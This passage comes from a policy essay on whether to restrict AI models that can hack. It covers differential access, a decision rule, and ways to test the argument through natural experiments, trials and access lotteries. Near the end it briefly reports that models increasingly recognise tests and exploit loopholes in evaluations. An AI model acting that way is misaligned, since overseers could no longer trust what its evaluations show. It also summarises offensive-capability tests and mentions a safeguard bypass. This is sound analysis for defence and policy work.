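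The Stimson Center also argues that efforts to restrict models draw money and attention away from better defenses. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's budget for 2027. The cut would probably hurt defenders, but nothing suggests that the government proposed it because it was restricting AI models, and a government can restrict models without cutting spending on defenses.

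The decision rule does not settle these objections, because they are about who should have power rather than whether defenders need the capability. Public criteria for membership, a right of appeal and outside audits would answer some of them without opening the models to everyone. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its objection applies much more strongly to a permanent system in which a company or an intelligence agency can refuse access without giving reasons.

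### Managing access and promoting it

The general idea behind these programs is *differential access*, a term that Ee and Kraprayoon say they coined in a 2025 report. It means shaping access to AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Under their three-level proposal, developers would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few selected defenders. Even the strictest level gives some defenders access, so the proposal is a version of the weak claim.

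The report also suggested a "rapid response force" of important defenders who would use AI to test and patch software. Its examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all joined Glasswing a year later.

In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon argued that managing access only gives defenders time to prepare, and that developers and governments must also promote access. They compared this with China's response to Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years but vaccinated too few vulnerable elderly people in that time, and many died when the restrictions ended. Hospitals, utilities and ports could likewise be unprepared when hacking models become widely available.

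They recommended three kinds of work:

- Decide whom to help first, for example providers that protect many customers or operators of water and power systems.
- Turn models into tools that suit those organizations. A US health research agency is spending more than $40 million on a program to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, which includes building digital copies of hospitals for testing.
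- Send engineers to organizations that cannot install or run the tools themselves.

In the decision rule, managing access limits the share of access that defenders lose, and promoting access raises conversion. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the American policy institute CSIS, makes a similar case and asks Congress to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. But it acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects, so nobody yet knows how well such help would work nationally.

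### When separation fails

Blocking specific tasks doesn't work when attackers and defenders do the same thing. A professional tester and a criminal may send the same commands to the same server, and the only difference is whether the owner gave permission. Vetting users can help, but the developer also has to know who owns the server. Vetting also does little to prevent laboratory accidents.

Vetting becomes impractical when there are too many defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Checking them all would be expensive, and some attackers would almost certainly get through. Anthropic therefore wants to make such capabilities generally available with strong safeguards, but in June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built good enough safeguards. Encryption is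 the extreme case. Restricting it to selected users would leave most of the people who need it unprotected, so the defensive need still justifies leaving it unrestricted.

All of these methods lose their purpose once an equal open-weight model is available. Attackers can download that model, so the program mainly excludes people who follow the rules or do not know how to run the open one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A developer can respond by opening the old model to everyone and reserving a newer, stronger one for vetted defenders. This preserves some of the defenders' lead, but only if they can fix flaws with the newer model faster than attackers can exploit them with the old one.

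## How to test the argument with data

Both sides have argued mostly from examples, although they could measure much of what they disagree about. The decision rule divides the dispute into six quantities. To test the argument, an analyst has to choose how to measure each one and decide, before seeing any results, which values would count for or against leaving the capability unrestricted.

### Measurements and thresholds

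| Quantity | What to measure | What supports leaving the capability unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker delay (Δa) | Time until attackers can get an equal tool at a price they can pay | Days or weeks |
| Marginal risk (A) | Extra harm per year when attackers have the capability instead of the best tool already available | Little extra harm |
| Preventable harm (V) | Yearly harm that defenders could prevent if all their work with the capability succeeded | A large amount |
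| Need (n) | Share of the defensive gain that disappears when defenders use the best safer substitute | Close to 1 |
| Conversion (c) | Share of defenders' work with the capability that becomes protection in use by a set date | Close to 1 |
| Lost access (Δd) | Share of defenders' access that the rule takes away | Close to 1 |

A and V need the same unit of harm, which is hard to agree on. Lohn notes that people use "offense-defense balance" for outcomes as different as money spent, damage done and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. In earlier work, he and his colleagues showed that cost estimates for offensive operations varied by a factor of a million. A count of compromised machines, or of days when a hospital could not treat patients, is less open to dispute than a dollar figure.

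Setting thresholds with ranges instead of single guesses shows how uncertain the estimates are. In the first invented example, need was 0.5, conversion was 0.3 and the broad restriction broke even at a delay of 39 days. If the analyst thinks need lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and conversion between 0.2 and 0.4, the break-even delay lies between 16 and 74 days. A measured delay of less than 16 days supports leaving the capability unrestricted, and a delay of more than 74 days supports the restriction. A delay between those limits supports neither choice until someone narrows the ranges. Publishing the limits before measuring the delay keeps either side from adjusting them to fit the result.

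### The suspension of June 2026

The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks like a natural experiment because the government did not time it around defenders' work. The claim to test, as summarized in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, is that removing the best models slows defenders but does not stop their adversaries. The suspension can test only the part about defenders, because no public record shows which attackers, if any, used Fable in the three days before the order.

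The treated group would be those who lost the capability, namely security teams that had started using Fable 5 and Glasswing partners that had Mythos 5. The comparison group would be teams that used other models throughout, matched by size, industry and the number of flaws they had fixed that spring. Partners that kept Mythos Preview need a separate group because they never lost access to a strong hacking model.

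The standard calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

effect = (treated during − treated before) − (comparison during − comparison before)

If treated teams went from 10 fixes a week to 8 while comparison teams went from 10 to 9, the estimated effect would be a loss of one fix a week. The other lost fix probably came from something that affected both groups, such as summer holidays.

But customers had the models for only three days before the suspension, so there is hardly any "before" period, and the suspension was more like a late launch than a withdrawal. A better plan would also cover the weeks before June 9, when almost nobody had the models, and the weeks after July 1, when customers had them again. If the models help defenders, treated teams should pull ahead of the others only after July 1. This comparison is still imperfect, because Fable returned with a stricter filter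 and some customers' access changed for other reasons. For example, heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its Hong Kong staff at about this time because of Anthropic's terms of use.

| Outcome | How to count it | Why an effect may not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | Serious flaws that an outsider has confirmed, by date of report | Other models find many of the same flaws |
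| Time to patch | Days from report to released fix, including flaws that still have no fix | Many fixes take longer than 18 days anyway |
| Known exploitation | Attacks on flaws that stayed open because of the suspension, counted until mid-2027 | Such attacks are rare, and victims notice them late |

Leaving unpatched flaws out of the second outcome would make slow teams look fast, because only their quick fixes would count.

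There are probably too few fixes and attacks to detect a realistic effect. Suppose each group would normally fix 100 serious flaws in 18 days. The groups could then differ by about 28 fixes by chance alone, so only a very large loss would be detectable. If substitutes covered 95 percent of the work, the true loss would be five fixes, and detecting a 5 percent loss would require about 3,100 fixes in each group. Data on attacks would be even less informative. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 0.45 percent of the published flaws credited to Anthropic, so if the suspension delayed 200 patches, we would expect about one known attack on those flaws, whether or not the delay made it possible.

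An analyst could announce in advance that a loss of at least 20 percent of fixes would support the critics if the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero, and that an interval ruling out any loss above 10 percent would count against them. With 100 fixes in each group, the result would most likely meet neither standard. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), all its other models stayed available, so a clear finding of no loss would show only that defenders could do without Fable while they had Opus 4.8, not that they could do without any model capable of hacking.

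Someone would also have had to plan the study quickly. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Those records could show who had begun security work with the model before June 12. If Anthropic deleted them on schedule, they were gone by mid-July.

### Trials that measure both sides

A controlled trial avoids many of these problems because the researchers decide who gets the capability. The most useful version has four conditions, each resembling a policy. The break-in rates here are invented.

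| Who has the capability | Break-ins that succeed | Policy it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 30% | A restriction that works on everyone |
| Attackers only | 60% | A restriction that only defenders obey |
| Defenders only | 10% | Selective access without leaks |
| Both sides | 25% | No restriction |

On these results, leaving the capability unrestricted is better than restricting it for everyone, but selective access is better still. This supports the defensive argument in part. Identifying the best policy required testing both attackers and defenders, because testing attackers alone would have shown only that the capability doubles successful break-ins, and testing defenders alone would have shown only that it cuts them by two thirds.

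Most existing trials tested either attackers or defenders, not both. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers by giving a random half of 157 people access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

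The trial ended in January 2026, and newer systems had made its results outdated by the time RAND published them in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. With models available in April, it solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. A trial of people with chatbots can therefore badly underestimate what the same people could do with an agent a few months later.

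*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a similar trial in a laboratory. Novices attempted tasks that simulate producing a virus from cloned genetic material. Of the 77 people with a language model, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few succeeded that the results are consistent with the model cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it by a factor of more than two and a half. This is weak evidence of safety, although headlines about "no significant difference" can make it sound strong.

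Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how much an AI agent helps defenders by randomly assigning 167 security analysts to sort suspicious emails with or without it. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times under less favorable assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. Most of the gain came from letting the agent dismiss emails it judged harmless. But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts working alone. The trial had no attackers who could learn to exploit this weakness, and Microsoft was testing its own product.

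In another similar trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators who used an agent to manage rules about who may log in were 48 percent more accurate on average and 43 percent faster. Neither agent does much that an attacker would want, so these gains cannot justify releasing a model that writes exploits. They are better evidence that safer tools can provide some of the protection.

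Other experiments put AI agents on both sides. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent built on the same model. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3 percent. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2 percent when they had to keep every intruder out as well. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found success rates of only 20 to 40 percent in such contests, with defense weaker than attack. Researchers therefore have to define a successful defense before the trial, since the definition can determine which side appears to win.

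These matches compare how well agents attack and defend, but they don't measure how much each side gains from AI, because no team worked without it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this by running an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without a defending agent. The attacker captured 41 to 100 percent of its targets on undefended networks and at most 55 percent on defended ones. But an undefended network is a very easy baseline to beat, and a fair test of the defensive gain would have compared the defending agent with human defenders.

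The same experiments suggest measuring need by comparing how well weaker and stronger models defend. A smaller model was almost useless as an attacker and captured no targets on one set of networks, but it defended those networks as well as the much stronger Opus 4.6, so defenders there hardly needed the more dangerous model. When the smaller model defended a more complex company network, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, so need may rise with the difficulty of the task. Both this study and the one by Balassone and colleagues came partly from Alias Robotics, which develops the agents they used.

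Another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) comes closest to the four-condition design. It gave strategic guidance to only the attacking agent, only the defending agent, or neither. When only the defender had guidance, it won 57.1 percent of its games and lost 28.6 percent in one scenario, and won 25 percent and lost 15 percent in another. But the guidance was added to a model that both sides already had. None of these trials randomly assigned the same restricted capability to human attackers and defenders and compared their gains.

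Researchers who run such a trial should also set realistic budgets. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, warns that as the best models become more expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for every system they protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one. A trial that gives both teams $1,000 to fight over a single server would miss this disadvantage.

### Admitting defenders in random order

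A developer that cannot give everyone access at once can learn a lot from the order in which it grants access. But comparing Project Glasswing's first partners with later ones would be misleading, because Anthropic did not choose them at random and required the later ones to meet security standards first. Organizations that meet such standards probably also patch faster than those that don't.

A lottery would remove this bias. Suppose 150 teams have passed the check and the developer can take on 50 at a time. It draws lots to decide which teams enter in January, April and July. Until July, the teams still waiting are a fair comparison group. They keep using the best model on general sale, so the difference between the groups measures only the protection that the restricted model adds. That difference already accounts for need, and it also accounts for conversion if the outcome is the number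 of serious flaws fixed on users' machines.

Monthly entry would end the comparison after two months, before many patches were ready. Entry every three months would show more but make some defenders wait longer. The experiment is responsible for that wait if the developer could have admitted everyone in January, but if it lacks the staff to do so, some defenders would have to wait anyway and a lottery does little harm. In either case, the developer could admit the few most critical organizations immediately and assign the rest their entry dates by lottery.

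Teams with access can also help teams still waiting for it, which makes the gain from access look smaller than it is. For example, when a browser maker fixes a flaw in a shared library, waiting teams that use the library benefit too. Counting only flaws in code that a team maintains itself reduces this problem. Randomizing the order of access doesn't measure leaks, so the developer would have to track misuse separately.

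### Comparing a capability with tools that already exist

Trials take months, but an analyst can compare a new capability with existing tools in days. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step procedure for open-weight models. The analyst identifies a specific threat, estimates the risk without the model, lists existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily defenders could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper found that many earlier studies of AI risks had skipped some of these steps. For example, a study showing that a chatbot can explain how to do something harmful gives little evidence of added risk if a search engine explains it equally well.

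In Anthropic's tests after the June order, weaker models reproduced the findings from Amazon's bypass. These tests cover the argument's step about added risk. Anthropic has since proposed scoring every new bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Only the first score measures added risk directly, but the others help estimate how many attackers would benefit and how soon.

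The measured gain from a new model depends heavily on the comparison. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws in the intended way, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which exploited 15. In a simulation of theft from programs that hold cryptocurrency, however, Mythos Preview took $35 million, only about 75 percent more than the next-best model tested. Opus 4.6 may be the wrong baseline for the flaws, since attackers would use the best model they could get. These tests do not measure harm, because they only show what a model can do to software that nobody is defending at the time.

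The method has a further weakness when developers release models often, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model adds 5 percent to the risk from existing tools, every release can look acceptable, but after 15 releases the risk has doubled. An analyst can correct for this by also comparing each model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as January 2025. This second comparison shows whether the whole industry needs a common rule, while the comparison with current tools shows what one developer can still prevent.

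### Errors that distort the results

Incident counts understate the value of both defensive work and restrictions, because nobody reports a break-in that a patch prevented or an attack that a criminal gave up for lack of a tool. Researchers can partly address this problem by planting flaws in test copies of a program and counting how many each team finds and fixes.

Researchers can also estimate how many flaws remain from the overlap between two independent searches. If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the program has roughly 40 × 30 / 12, or 100 flaws, of which about 42 are still unfound. The true numbers are probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

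A study can also miss attacks that are discovered late. Bilge and Dumitras found that zero-day attacks can go on for many months before anyone discloses the flaw, so a study that stops counting after three months could conclude that a release caused no attacks when victims have not yet noticed them. The analyst should set a much later date for the final count and treat earlier figures as provisional.

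Selection can make a capability look better than it is. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them. Each team chose which group to register in, so if skilled teams were more likely to build an AI agent, some of the difference came from their skill. Skill may also explain part of any difference between vetted defenders and everyone else.

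Interested parties produce much of the evidence, but their data can still be useful if they publish their study plan first, report every outcome it lists, and let an outsider check a random sample of the data. The data are even more useful if a supporter and an opponent of the restriction agree on the plan, because neither can easily reject the method afterwards.

### What a quiet record can show

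Counting past disasters is not a reliable way to estimate the risk of the worst outcomes, because they may be too rare to appear in the data. Let r be the chance of a disaster in any year, and assume that the years are independent. The chance of n years without a disaster is then (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for r gives the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk. After 20 years without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 13.9 percent a year. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, so ruling out a risk above 1 percent a year takes about 300 years without a disaster.

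If the disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, a risk of 15 percent a year means an average of 1,500 units of harm a year, far more than defenders could lose in the earlier examples. The true risk may be much lower than this bound, but we cannot distinguish a negligible risk from an intolerable one using only the absence of past disasters. For a model that has been on sale for one year, the exact bound is 95 percent, which is too high to be useful.

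Combining the records of similar laboratories lowers the upper bound on the risk from each one, but not on the risk from the whole group. Twenty laboratories with 15 quiet years each provide 300 laboratory-years, which lowers the bound for one laboratory to 1 percent a year. The bound for all twenty together is still about 20 percent, the same as for a single record of 15 quiet years. For AI, it is doubtful even that the years are independent, because models improve so quickly that last year's record describes a different capability.

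Analysts can count smaller events that come before a disaster, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did with laboratory infections. Infections are common enough to count, but analysts still have to estimate how often one would start a pandemic. For AI models that can hack, the smaller events might be break-ins to the computer networks of power or water companies in which the intruders caused no damage.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

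Governments often have to act before any of these methods produces a result. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Expert forecasts can fill some of the gap if they concern events that someone can check. "Will a downloadable model exploit at least 140 of those 898 flaws by June 30, 2027?" has a definite answer, whereas "Will attackers catch up soon?" is too vague. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. A forecaster who said 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. After several questions, a government can give more weight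 to forecasters who have done well. Good scores on attacker delay do not prove that someone can forecast pandemics, for which there are too few events to score.

An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken restriction, as long as officials cannot renew the restriction out of habit. The date should be based on the estimated time it will take attackers to get the capability anyway. If they will probably catch up in five months, a two-year restriction would mostly burden defenders.

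A restriction can end sooner if its end depends on a measured result. It might lapse as soon as an independent tester finds that a downloadable model exploits 140 of the 898 flaws when tested under the same conditions as Mythos Preview. It could also lapse once users have installed patches for 90 percent of the serious flaws that vetted defenders have reported.

Triggers depend on tests that people and models can game. A developer can train its model on the test. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The tester should keep some tasks secret and use more than one benchmark. A trigger also needs a final date as a backup, in case the test stops measuring what matters or nobody pays for it.

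### A checklist for a new case

1. Who are the attackers and defenders, and exactly what would the rule stop each of them from doing?
2. How long would the rule delay each group of attackers, given their money and skill?
3. What could attackers do with the capability that they cannot do with today's best available tool, or with the tools of a fixed earlier date?
4. How much protection would defenders lose if they used the best safer substitute?
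5. What share of defenders' earlier findings became protection in use, and how long did that take?
6. Could selective access or a narrower rule preserve most of that protection?
7. Who produced the evidence, what do they stand to gain, and did they publish their plan before they had results?
8. Is the worst outcome so rare that a quiet record says little about it?
9. What date or measurement would end the restriction, and who would check it?
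10. What result would make each side change its mind?
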